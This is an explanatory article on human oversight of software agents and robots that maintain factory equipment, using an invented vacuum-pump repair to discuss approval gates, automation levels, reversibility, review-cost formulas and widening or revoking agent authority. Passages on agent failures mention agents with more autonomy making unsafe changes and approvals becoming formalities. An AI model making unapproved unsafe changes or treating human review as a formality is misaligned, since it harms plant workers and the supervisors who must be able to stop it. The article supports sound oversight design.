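# Human oversight of machines that maintain other machines in automated factories

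## What automated maintenance is and how far it has come

Automated maintenance is the use of software and robots to inspect, diagnose and service the production machines in a factory. A robot may walk a fixed route and photograph pressure gauges. A program may compare a machine's latest vibration readings with last month's and order a spare part, and a robot arm may unscrew a worn component and fit a new one. People still do most of this work. As machines take over parts of it, factories have to arrange human oversight, which means deciding which actions need a person's consent and how someone can stop a job that is going wrong.

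The maintained machine is the production machine that needs inspection or repair. A maintenance robot physically inspects or services it. A maintenance agent is software that diagnoses faults and proposes or orders work. It is often built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching, approving or stopping what the robot and the agent do.

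Companies want automated maintenance mainly because stopped machines are expensive. In NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026), Bill Good, vice president of manufacturing at GE Appliances, said halting one assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute. At that rate, a line that fails at the start of an eight-hour night shift and waits for the morning crew costs $144,000 to $240,000. In semiconductor plants, known as fabs, having people service equipment also carries risks. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*, lists contamination, uneven results and exposure to hazardous materials. SEMI is the trade association of the chip-making supply chain, and much of the recent activity in automated maintenance is in its members' plants.

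### Kinds of maintenance

Corrective maintenance repairs a machine after it has failed. Preventive maintenance services a machine on a fixed schedule or after a fixed amount of work. Predictive maintenance uses measurements such as vibration, heat or sound to estimate when a machine will fail, and schedules service before then. Prescriptive maintenance also recommends what to do about the predicted failure.

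In a chip factory, or fab, a tool may be due for preventive service after processing several hundred wafers, the silicon discs that become chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency* describes the interval as a compromise, because too little maintenance leads to unexpected crashes and too much leaves the tool idle for work it did not need. Predictive maintenance is an attempt to avoid that compromise. Many plants still lack even a reliable schedule. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that, in the older fabs it had worked with, 40 to 70% of maintenance time went on repairing tools that were already down. It also cites McKinsey's estimate that an hour of planned maintenance typically saves three or four hours of unplanned maintenance.

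None of these categories depends on whether people or machines do the work. Technicians can run a preventive programme, and a robot could in principle carry out a corrective repair. The term "autonomous maintenance" can cause confusion because in factory management it traditionally means upkeep by human machine operators. IBM's *What is autonomous maintenance?* defines it as a practice in which operators, rather than maintenance staff, do the routine cleaning, inspection and simple repairs. It places the practice within total productive maintenance, an approach that spreads responsibility for equipment beyond the maintenance department. Here, "automated maintenance" always means work by software or robots, and "autonomous" describes automation that acts without waiting for a person.

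### One job, from fault to restart

IBTimes Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* describes the sub-fab, a cramped level of pumps, pipes and support equipment beneath a fab's production floor. Suppose a vacuum pump there, which keeps a process chamber on the floor above at very low pressure, has worn bearings. It is two in the morning, nobody is on either floor, and a supervisor is watching several areas of the plant from a control room. The example is invented, but its seven steps are those of an ordinary repair.

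1. Detect. The pump's vibration has been climbing for a week, and tonight a maintenance robot on its round records a hot bearing housing.

2. Diagnose. A maintenance agent looks for the cause. Worn bearings fit the readings. So would a partly blocked exhaust pipe, and a loose vibration sensor would explain some of them.

3. Decide. The pump could run until morning, at the risk that it seizes and spoils the wafers in the chamber, or it could stop now. If the choice is to repair it, the result is a work order: the formal instruction to do the job, with its parts, its steps and the record to keep.

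4. Isolate. Before anyone or anything opens the pump, its electricity, process gas, purge gas and cooling water have to be off and locked off, and the rotor has to be at rest.

5. Repair. A technician or a maintenance robot replaces the bearings, or swaps the whole pump for a spare.

6. Test. The pump runs again without product in the chamber, while a person or a program looks for leaks and confirms that it reaches the required pressure.

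7. Return to service. Somebody with the authority to do so, or a program acting on a rule that such a person has set, accepts the test results and lets the chamber produce again.

Real jobs seldom run so neatly. In *From Reactive to Prescriptive*, Robison, Unwin and Kovalchick describe one from Intel Foundry, Intel's chip-making business, where an inspection robot on a routine round of boiler pumps detected hot water moving through the line of a pump that was switched off. The robot alerted the area's technicians, who did all the work after that. They isolated the pump to diagnose it, found a failed gasket, and repaired it. They had to isolate the pump first because nobody could be sure of the cause without opening it. This matters for oversight because whoever approves a repair is often relying on a guess, and the first solid evidence arrives only after the machine has been taken apart.

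### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when an action waits for a person's approval, and on the loop when the automation acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an agent with a supervisor in the loop must request permission to shut down a pump and wait until an authorised person approves or refuses. If the supervisor is on the loop, the agent gives notice of the shutdown and proceeds unless someone stops it.

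The difference matters most when the supervisor does nothing, perhaps because another alarm has come in. If the supervisor is in the loop, the pump keeps running and may seize. If the supervisor is on the loop, the shutdown goes ahead, even if the real fault is a loose sensor and the pump is healthy. Which default is safer depends on whether delay or error does more damage at that step, so one job can sensibly use both, with inspection running while a supervisor watches and isolation waiting for a signature. Being on the loop also requires that the person can notice a problem and intervene in time, which rules out a supervisor who learns of a shutdown only after the rotor has stopped. Engineers also use finer scales, known as levels of automation.

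### Why a repair is harder to supervise than production

At a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, cameras watch the assembly line for mistakes such as the wrong gasket on an oven. When a camera detects one, NPR reported, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music until someone comes. This is a fairly pure example of production supervision. Stopping costs money but leaves the line in a state people understand, and the guards stay shut throughout. Once someone has changed the gasket, the same line starts again.

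Work on the vacuum pump involves removing covers and disconnecting gas lines. A technician may also have to suspend a safety function, an engineered protection such as an interlock that cuts the power when a guard opens, to turn or test the machine while it is exposed. During that time, the supervisor cannot rely on all the protections that are normally in place. A stop command does not necessarily reduce the danger. A pump with one pipe joint undone may leak whatever is left in the pipe, and a robot arm that stops while holding a heavy part creates a new hazard. At each point in the job, the supervisor needs to know whether the machine can reach a safe state, a condition such as stopped and de-energised in which it can wait without causing harm.

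The supervisor also has worse information during a repair. In normal production, supervisors can reasonably trust a machine's own instruments most of the time, but in a repair those instruments may be faulty. If the supervisor has only a rising vibration trace, approving the agent's diagnosis adds very little, because both are relying on the same sensor, which may be loose. An independent reading, from the robot's thermal camera or from somebody standing next to the pump, is more useful than a second look at the same screen.

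Finally, maintenance changes the machine that will run afterwards. A production error usually spoils some product, but a badly fitted bearing stays in the pump and may fail weeks later, on another supervisor's shift, with nothing on the screen to connect the failure to the repair. Even a good repair changes the machine's normal readings, since a new pump will not vibrate quite like the old one, and alarm limits tuned to the old one may no longer fit. The restart therefore needs its own approval, separate from approval of the repair.

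### Inspection robots are at work

The largest published figures for robotic inspection in a fab come from GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, and Boston Dynamics, which supplies its four-legged Spot robots. In a November press release, Boston Dynamics (2026) reported that two Spots in the sub-fab areas of GlobalFoundries' Singapore site had travelled nearly 900 kilometres and completed more than 90,000 inspections since April, with a 99% mission success rate. Together, the two robots averaged about 400 inspections a day. GlobalFoundries also moved 875 routine inspections to the newest version of the system in two weeks and plans to more than double that number. It has used Spot in Vermont for more than four years and will extend its use across sites in New York, Vermont, Dresden and Singapore.

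The companies reported these numbers themselves. The 99% is the completion rate for missions, which are automated rounds that each take the robot past many inspection points. It does not measure how many readings were correct, and the companies published no count of faults found, faults missed or false alarms. A supervisor needs those counts to decide how far to trust an alert about a hot bearing.

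The case for a walking robot is largely economic. In an earlier Boston Dynamics case study, Samantha Garrison of GlobalFoundries explained that much of the plant's support equipment lasts a long time and changes slowly, so fitting permanent sensors to all of it would not pay. Spot carries one set of sensors from machine to machine, and software from a partner company, Levatas, interprets the gauges and heat images. The system then alerts someone that a machine is too hot or that a trend points to a failure. A photo caption in Subhani (2026), *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries’ quest to equip humanoid robots*, describes a Spot in Singapore now going a little further by reporting potential issues "along with recommended solutions". This is prescriptive maintenance as defined above, though a caption is weak evidence of how good the recommendations are.

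Intel's robots do a similar job. According to Robison and colleagues, all Intel engineers, the robots make 16 kinds of visual, thermal and acoustic inspection, and a person doing the same round would have to walk 18,000 steps a day. The engineers treat physical work as a future possibility. They suggest that a technician could remotely operate a robot with an arm to turn a valve or move tools. The technician would still be in charge of each movement.

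Maintenance agents have come about as far as the inspection robots. According to TechTarget, their present role in industry is to coordinate work by determining what needs attention, which technician to assign, which part the job requires and when a person should review a recommendation. Use in live production remains limited, and people still verify the output where companies cannot yet prove that the agents are reliable. In October 2026, the trade press still described further automation as a possibility. The summary of *Slashing 'Wrench Time'* (Bendigeri, 2026) states that agentic and physical AI "could" automate the coordination and execution of repairs.

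### Repair robots are mostly plans

Plant Services reported that Lam Research's robot Dextro services wafer-processing equipment at several fabs. Most other automated maintenance programmes are at an earlier stage.

Samsung Electronics set up a team on 1 September 2026 to develop and deploy robots in its fabs, according to industry sources cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The likely first target is equipment maintenance, which contractors and on-site engineers now perform. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, specifies preventive maintenance. The team is reportedly defining the robots' routes and work areas and how the plant stores parts. It also has to standardise maintenance procedures before robots can follow them, because components sit in different places on different tools.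 Later reports, including TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028*, give 2028 as the target for bringing robots into the fabs. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) points out that the available information includes neither task times nor how often a person would have to intervene; the second omission matters more for planning supervision.

Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, announced in August 2026 that it was developing robotic maintenance and troubleshooting agents with Nvidia. According to Evertiq's *Tokyo Electron, Nvidia expand collaboration for agentic AI, robotics* (2026), the company feeds its equipment designs into digital twins (simulated copies of the equipment) so that robots can train on many configurations faster than they could on real machines. The agents are meant to analyse faults, and other software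 is meant to lengthen the time between wet cleanings. Herald Business reports that the ultimate aim is to automate equipment operation. Neither account names a chip factory where such a robot is working or gives a date by which one will be.

GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, at its sites in early 2027. The company wants to find out what a humanoid might usefully do in a fab and to start training Atlas on specific tasks. It has therefore not yet committed to any repair job for the robot.

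In a survey from July and August 2025, 79 respondents from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix expected the semiconductor industry to need 8.23 years on average to reach automated preventive maintenance, which would be late 2033. About half of them answered ten years. SEMI, the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association and a Korean research consortium published a white paper based partly on the survey in March 2026, and the Korean business daily 아시아경제 reported the result in *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"*.

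The white paper's explanation is that fabs lack common standards. Tools differ so much in structure and surroundings that nobody can set a standard payload, working space or angle of approach for a robot, and there are no agreed criteria for verifying that a robot is safe to use. Equipment makers organise operating data and part histories differently, so it is hard to build a prediction program that works across a plant. Parts also arrive in packaging meant for people to handle. According to Shim, more than 97% of component logistics is not designed for robotic handling, so even a capable repair robot would need a person to unpack its spares.

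The 8.23-year figure calls for some caution because it is a forecast by 79 people, although Shim's description of it as an average "gap" between recognition and deployment makes it sound like a measurement. The respondents were probably not a representative sample either, since SEMI openly invited people to take part, and Shim extended the invitation to companies worldwide in *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*. SEMI concluded that the obstacle is missing standards, not missing technology, which is a convenient finding for a body that writes the industry's standards. The finding does fit what Samsung's team is reportedly working on, and the abstract of *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, a SEMICON Korea keynote on the same subject, likewise describes automated preventive maintenance as limited to "isolated pilot projects". Deployment could come sooner than forecast if robots learn to handle unstandardised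 tools and packaging, which is roughly the aim of Tokyo Electron's simulated training. But better software alone will not change the design of machines that fabs have already installed.

Work on standards for maintenance robots has barely begun. In June 2026, a Japanese SEMI committee's agenda included a tentatively titled proposal for a guide to communication with these robots and listed the committee's general maintenance task force as dormant (SEMI, *Information and Control Japan TC Chapter Agenda*, 2026). Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have reportedly started talks on a shared charging specification for mobile robots (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). Robots from different manufacturers may currently need separate charging stations.

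### Lights-out factories

A lights-out or "dark" factory keeps producing with nobody on the floor. The published claims do not extend to plants running entirely without people, which would be strong evidence that automated repair is further along than the chipmakers' programmes suggest.

Xiaomi says that its smartphone factory in Beijing operates around the clock without human production workers on the shop floor, which does not rule out maintenance workers. The output figures in Business Today's *‘So much to learn from China!’* are maximum capacities, and they are inconsistent because one phone a second would be about 31 million a year, while the company claims up to 10 million. At a plant of the Chinese carmaker NIO, one section runs without light or heating. Daniele Nadalin of McKinsey, who visited it, is enthusiastic about the model in Infobae's *Robots de punta a punta, así funcionan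 las fábricas oscuras de autos* (2026), but he lists predictive and corrective maintenance among the jobs that people move into in such factories.

Chinese state media describe a similar situation. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, the Xinhua reporters 武 and 洪 (2026) visited an ore-processing plant of the steelmaker Ansteel, where inspection and cleaning robots move around two large mills. Staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. The report mentions no robot that repairs a mill.

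Unattended production already works for repetitive jobs. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) reports that a machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run through the night by itself, but that a change in the product mix or a single fixture drifting out of tolerance can easily disrupt it. On maintenance, Singh cites interviews with practitioners whose efforts are mostly pilots and narrow applications such as spotting anomalies. Many of their digital twins are really "digital shadows", dashboards that receive data from the equipment but give a model no way to control it, so a person still has to read them.

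In a well-equipped plant in 2026, a robot could plausibly find the hot bearing on the vacuum pump at two in the morning, and an agent could suggest the cause and draft the work order. In almost any factory, a technician would still have to come in and change the pump.

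## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A maintenance job consists of many small actions, and a supervisor cannot sensibly approve all of them. On the night of the pump fault, the agent might request another temperature reading, a set of bearings from the store, a new alarm limit and permission to stop the pump. Requiring approval for every request would keep the supervisor busy with routine ones such as thermal photographs, but requiring none would let software stop a process chamber full of wafers because a sensor has come loose. Plants therefore have to sort actions in advance. Some can go ahead automatically. Others wait at an approval gate, where the job halts until an authorised person says yes or no. A few should be off limits to the automation.

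### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have described the division of work between people and computers in levels since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors, and set out a scale of ten levels. In the simplified wording that later writers use, and applied to the decision to stop the pump, the levels are:

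1. The computer gives no help. The supervisor decides and acts alone.
2. The computer lists all the options, such as running on, slowing down, stopping or switching to a standby pump.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few options.
4. The computer recommends one option, stopping the pump.
5. The computer stops the pump if the supervisor approves.
6. The computer stops the pump after a set time unless the supervisor vetoes it.
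7. The computer stops the pump and then notifies the supervisor.
8. The computer stops the pump and reports it only if the supervisor asks.
9. The computer stops the pump and reports it only if its own program selects the event for reporting.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the supervisor.

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, while level 6 puts the supervisor on the loop. At level 7 the supervisor is notified too late to prevent the stop, and from level 8 up the supervisor may not know that anything has happened.

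However, a single level of automation describes a whole job poorly. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

In the pump example, the level of automation varies by stage. The robot and the vibration sensor acquire the information without human involvement. The agent does most of the analysis when it ranks worn bearings as a more likely cause than a blocked exhaust or a loose sensor. At the third stage, the agent recommends a repair tonight and the supervisor decides, which is level 4 or 5. A technician then isolates the pump and changes the bearings by hand, which is level 1.

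Each step of the job also contains the four stages. Isolation involves reading pressures, working out whether gas remains in the line, deciding whether the pump is safe to open, and closing and locking the valves. A plant could automate the pressure readings and leave the rest to people.

Approval usually comes at the third stage and depends heavily on the first two, because the supervisor sees the readings that the agent selected and the causes that it ranked. If the loose sensor is missing from the list, a tired supervisor may well not think of it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. In maintenance, for example, a supervisor reading the agent's summary has not heard the pump, as a technician who used to walk the sub-fab would have.

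### Industrial autonomy scales

Industry has produced its own scales. In *Industrial autonomy*, Chen and Fiske, who both work for the industrial automation vendor Yokogawa, describe six levels, from 0 to 5. They illustrate the higher levels with a pump that has a leaking seal.

At levels 0 and 1, people do much of the work by hand, mostly from paper instructions. Chen and Fiske place industry today at level 2, where automated systems run most production but people still open valves, read gauges and make inspection rounds. At level 3, the pump's software takes account of what the pump is carrying. A leak of hazardous fluid requires an immediate shutdown, but a pump leaking water might run until someone can repair it. At level 4, the software can also book the repair for a convenient time and pick a qualified technician. At level 5, which Chen and Fiske call highly idealised, the plant prints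 the spare part and a robot fits it.

Mo, Monetti and colleagues (2023), in *A maturity model for the autonomy of manufacturing systems*, use five levels instead, and grade a factory on features such as data handling, cybersecurity and recovery from failure. The earlier scales they list have three to six levels. "Level 4" therefore means very little unless the scale is named. It is a recommendation that a person can ignore on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while Chen and Fiske's level 4 includes a pump that can shut down a process. For Mo and colleagues, it is a factory where people still monitor the response to major disturbances. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines levels by the user's role, and its level 4 is an agent that asks for approval only at failures and risky moments.

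The factory scales don't help much in deciding which actions need approval because they mostly grade what a plant can do. Chen and Fiske's pump would be at level 4 whether it stopped at once, stopped after a minute's notice, or stopped only after a person approved. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes grading permission separately, so that a very capable agent can still have narrow permissions.

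The prototype control system for mines in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) is closer to what a supervisor needs. It has three modes, which the operator sets separately for each agent and each class of situation. In suggestion mode, the agent proposes an action and a dispatcher decides. In approval mode, the agent acts once the dispatcher agrees. In automatic mode, the agent acts alone but can take only pre-authorised, reversible actions. One weakness is that safety-critical actions go to a person only if the mode settings require it. The reference design includes an independent layer of safety rules, but the prototype does not, and a maintenance agent is still only planned.

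### Reversibility

Reversibility is probably the most useful single test for deciding which maintenance actions need a person's approval, because an action seldom needs approval overnight if someone can undo a mistake by morning. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, reversibility depends on the action itself and how hard it is to roll back in practice, so a supervisor's approval does not make an action any easier to undo.

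The damage an action could do also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact, then applies three rules in order. The system first blocks any action on a prohibited list, then allows low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person for approval. Because the prohibitions come first, no later rule can allow a prohibited action. The table applies this approach to the invented pump, and its entries are illustrative judgements.

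| Proposed action | Can someone undo it? | Likely harm if it is wrong | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the robot for a second reading | Nothing to undo | A few minutes of robot time | Automatic |
| Order a set of bearings | Usually, by cancelling or returning them | Delivery and restocking fees | Automatic below a spending limit |
| Raise the vibration alarm limit | The setting, yes; a warning missed in the meantime, no | A seized pump | Approval |
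| Stop the pump with wafers in the chamber | The pump may restart, but the wafers may be scrap | Lost product | Approval, unless a reading passes a fixed danger limit |
| Open the pump | Only by finishing the job | Leaks, contamination, injury | Approval, after isolation |
| Bypass a guard interlock | Not if someone gets hurt | Injury or death | Never by the automation |

Changing the alarm limit is the easiest of these actions to misjudge. If the bearings get worse overnight and no alarm sounds, restoring the old limit in the morning doesn't undo the damage. A software designer might still class the change as reversible because anyone can reset the number in seconds. The classification also depends on circumstances. For example, stopping the same pump is harmless when the chamber is empty.

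### When approval pays

For actions between the obvious cases, a plant can estimate whether a review is worth what it costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied expected-value reasoning to a neighbouring problem, whether a person or a machine should be the one to detect failures. Their criterion combines the probability of a failure, the rates at which each side misses failures or raises false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. A simpler formula will do for approving a repair:

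value of review = p·d·C − [h + D·t + (1 − p)·r·L]

The first term is the saving, where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, d is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and C is the cost of a wrong repair. The terms in brackets are the costs. The reviewer's time costs h. The job waits for t hours, and each hour of downtime costs D. Reviewers also reject good proposals at a rate r, and each such rejection costs L.

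In this invented example, 2% of proposals are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of those, and a wrong repair costs $200,000. A review costs $50 of the reviewer's time and delays the job by half an hour, and each hour of delay costs $4,000. The reviewer also rejects 5% of good proposals, and each of those rejections costs $3,000.

- Saving: 0.02 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $2,400
- Cost: $50 + ($4,000 × 0.5) + (0.98 × 0.05 × $3,000) = $50 + $2,000 + $147 = $2,197
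- Value of review: +$203

If the supervisor takes an hour to answer, the cost rises to $4,197 and the value falls to −$1,797. The break-even delay is about 33 minutes.

Waiting accounts for $2,000 of the $2,197 cost, so the timing of the request matters more than the reviewer's wages or occasional wrong rejections. If the pump can safely keep running while the request waits, there is no downtime cost and the same review is worth $2,203. In the example, the vibration had been climbing for a week, so the agent could have asked for approval on a weekday afternoon, when the review would have cost almost nothing.

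The catch rate is harder to estimate. If it drops from 60% to 50%, the half-hour review loses $197. It may well drop as a plant adds gates, because reviews can get worse when requests become too frequent or reviewers are short of time (*Agent-Native Applications*, 2026). A new gate that looks worthwhile by itself can therefore lower the catch rate at existing gates.

The formula also treats each proposal separately. In a real repair, the parts order, the isolation plan and the work steps all depend on the diagnosis, so one unreviewed mistake spreads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the average cost of an action:

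R(1 − a) + H·a(1 + βa)

In this version, a is the share of actions that go ahead without review, R is the cost of reviewing one action, H is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when H is greater than R and none when H is less than R. If errors spread and H is less than R, the cheapest value of a is (R − H)/(2βH), up to a maximum of 1.

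In the worked cases, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should act unreviewed 78% of the time. When expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the share falls to 8%, and when it exceeds the review cost, the share is zero. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it overstates the value of review. Even so, the drop from 78% to 8% suggests that a plant should be slow to automate early steps, such as diagnosis, that all later steps depend on.

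### Where the calculation fails

A calculation of this kind should not decide whether to risk injuring someone. If the formula counts an injury as a sum of money, a high enough downtime cost will outweigh it. GE Appliances puts the cost of a stopped line at $300 to $500 a minute, so a half-hour wait costs $9,000 to $15,000. At that rate, the review in the example would cost more than it saves, even though the repair would be just as dangerous to the technician. A reviewer who catches 60% of dangerous proposals also misses 40%, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a guard interlock.

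The formula is harder to apply to rare and very expensive errors, because a plant is unlikely to do enough similar repairs to tell how often they occur. Suppose that one proposal in 100,000 would cause a gas release costing $50 million. With a 60% catch rate, review saves an average of $300 per proposal, less than the $2,197 it costs, so the formula favours skipping it. If the true rate is one in 1,000, review saves $30,000 and is clearly worthwhile. The average is also a poor guide for a company that a single accident could close. Sheridan and Parasuraman recognised that expected value is not the only possible criterion.

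A fixed prohibition works better in both situations. A plant can rule that no software command may bypass a guard interlock, open a gas valve while the pump is apart, or restart a machine that someone has locked out. Such a rule requires no estimate of p, and if something independent of the agent enforces it, it works just as well when the supervisor is tired. But a fixed prohibition can also block necessary work. Technicians sometimes need to run a machine with a guard open to find a fault, so the prohibition should apply only to the automation, and a trained person should do that work under a separate procedure.

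Software developers have begun to use the same idea. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026), whose company makes controls for software agents, sort computer commands into 33 classes. Thirteen of these classes can never become automatic, however good the agent's record, because their severity is above a set threshold.

### The case for autonomy and the case for control

Speed is the simplest argument for more autonomy. *On the Loop* (Fagan, 2022) argues that faster automation pushes people from being in the loop to being on it, because there is no time for prior approval. A failing pump, for example, may seize before a supervisor can respond. The argument is strongest for actions that lead to a safe state, such as stopping a pump whose chamber is empty. It is much weaker for opening the pump, which can nearly always wait half an hour.

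Staff shortages are another reason to limit mandatory approval. Mo and colleagues list worker availability among the pressures on manufacturers, and when actions require a signature, work must wait for the one supervisor on the night shift. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software development, notes that review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more work. A factory that doubles its inspection robots has the same problem unless most of the extra findings can be acted on without review.

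Chen and Fiske add that robots can work in places that are hazardous to people, and that they do not forget or skip steps. They offer no measurements, and a robot that follows every instruction will also follow the incorrect ones. More importantly, safety is a reason to have robots do the physical work but only a weak reason to remove approval, since a supervisor can approve a robot's next step from a control room.

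The first argument for human control is that agents may mishandle unfamiliar faults. In *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed industrial agents that use language models and found that they often rely on predefined workflows. These agents tend to lack knowledge of industrial processes, and their outputs vary because the models are probabilistic. They also struggle to track how later steps depend on the physical results of earlier ones. Ren and colleagues warn that such errors can damage equipment if there are no reliable checks before execution. People also misdiagnose unfamiliar faults, but a technician can inspect the equipment or call the manufacturer.

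Local knowledge is the other advantage people have. A technician may remember that a pump's sensor bracket worked loose in the spring and that a contractor moved the exhaust pipe last week. The agent cannot use these facts if they are not in the maintenance system. This knowledge is most valuable just before an irreversible step, when there is still time to change the plan.

Turner, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Human in the Loop*, reviewed just over 100 papers on manufacturing and related technology and concluded that even the most autonomous production would, at least initially, need human supervision. They cite a study of a NASA system for operating satellites automatically. Operators had to intervene a significant number of times, but they could not inspect the system's lower-level decisions to see what had gone wrong.

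Approval has limits as a safeguard. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents with deployed AI agents into 12 kinds of failure, and every kind occurred at both of the autonomy levels it compares. The level affected what form a failure took, how far it spread and whether anyone could undo it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a similar pattern in computer-network operations, where agents with little autonomy mainly waste time and give bad advice, while agents with more autonomy make unsafe changes. It presents this as a qualitative rule, not a measurement. If the same is true in factories, requiring approval will limit the damage from a bad agent but won't improve the agent.

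Much of the disagreement disappears when people consider particular actions. Speed is a good reason to let the automation stop the pump when a reading passes a danger limit. Local knowledge and irreversibility are good reasons to require a person's approval before anyone opens the pump, and again before it returns to service.

### Widening authority on a record

A plant can start by requiring approval for nearly every action and drop requirements as evidence builds up. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests using the approvals as evidence. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, software may be able to make those decisions safely, while frequent overrides may mean the agent needs tighter limits.

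*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs that sets approval rules separately for each class of action. A person must still approve every job submission. The agent would be allowed to resubmit jobs after a repair without approval only if evidence showed that it does this reliably without human correction. A factory could likewise let its agent order bearings without approval at first, then schedule repairs, and only much later stop a pump.

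With each of these changes, the plant approves a rule instead of individual actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that such rules permit. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks before acting at its boundary, and either hands the matter over or does nothing outside it. When it is unclear whether an action meets the conditions, the agent may proceed only if the probability that the action meets them reaches a threshold, which is higher for more severe actions. A plant might require 80% for a parts order and 99% for a shutdown. The source of the probability matters a lot, because an agent that makes its own estimate may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar fault.

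Approval records are also easy to misread. With the invented figures used earlier, an agent that makes 150 repair proposals gets about three wrong. The reviewer rejects about two of those, along with about seven good proposals. Roughly four in five rejections are therefore the reviewer's mistakes, and the wrong proposal that the reviewer missed is recorded as an approval.

The outcome of the repair is better evidence. Outcomes are easier to check in maintenance than in many kinds of office work, because a technician who opens a pump can see whether the bearings were worn. However, technicians can make this check only when the agent recommends a repair. If it recommends leaving the machine alone, nobody opens it, and a missed fault goes unrecorded until the machine fails.

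The record is even less useful if nobody really reviewed the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent already has more autonomy than the policy grants it if approval is a formality. The paper recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect. A plant could do the same by occasionally submitting a false work order for approval.

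Even an accurate record with no failures is weak evidence about rare faults. Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean approvals in a row cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate as high as 25.9%. An agent that fails that often still has a one-in-twenty chance of ten straight successes. By the same calculation, ruling out a failure rate of 2% takes 149 consecutive successes, or almost three years at one repair a week. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000, or more than 57 years.

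These figures assume that future jobs will resemble past ones, which is least likely for unusual faults. If a loose sensor causes one alert in 200, there is a 78% chance that a record of 50 jobs includes no such case. The plant would then be giving the agent authority over a fault the agent has never handled there. A long run of routine approvals can justify automating routine work such as ordering bearings, but not removing an approval requirement meant to prevent a rare disaster.

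A plant also needs a way to take authority back from an agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions should be able to shrink as well as grow, because an agent changes whenever someone updates its model, instructions, tools or stored memory. Conditions can change too. If a fab updates its maintenance agent or installs a different make of pump, the old record no longer describes the work ahead, and the affected actions should need approval again until there is a new record.

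## Turning fault signals into a diagnosis

Before a supervisor approves a repair, several programs reduce a large amount of data to a few lines of text. This reduction is necessary because nobody could read the raw signal, but each step discards information that might show that the diagnosis is wrong.

### From vibration to a draft work order

Suppose the vibration sensor on the vacuum pump takes 10,000 readings a second. A small computer beside the pump reduces each minute's 600,000 readings to one figure for the overall strength of the vibration, and sends only that figure to the control room. The supervisor sees a curve of these figures but not the detailed shape of the signal, which includes the regular pulses that help an analyst tell a damaged bearing from a loose bolt.

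A second program then calculates an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the figure is. A simple version counts standard deviations from the machine's average:

z = (x − μ)/σ

If a pump normally vibrates at 2.0 millimetres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reading of 3.2 scores 4 because it is four standard deviations above normal. The supervisor may see the score but can't tell the cause from it. The score also depends on what the program treats as normal. If the program recalculates the average every week, a bearing that wears slowly enough may never look unusual.

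The alarm reduces the score to a yes or no. A plant might set the threshold at 3 and require the score to stay above it for ten minutes, which filters out brief disturbances such as a passing cart. The supervisor gets one line in an alarm list. A pump that scores 2.9 doesn't appear, and unless the list shows priorities, a score of 3.1 looks the same as a score of 9.

Next, the maintenance agent looks for a cause. It might assign a 70% probability to worn bearings, 20% to a blocked exhaust and 10% to a loose sensor. It may never consider a cause that is missing from the plant's records of failure types. Finally, the agent drafts a work order, which usually names one cause because a technician needs one job to do. A supervisor who opens only the work order sees "replace bearings", a part number and a four-hour slot, but not the 30% chance that the bearings are fine.

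### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a plant has 1,000 machines and 10 of them will fail this week. A detector catches 90% of the failing machines (9) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 (49.5 on average). The supervisor gets about 58 alarms, and only 9 of them, or 15%, are real.

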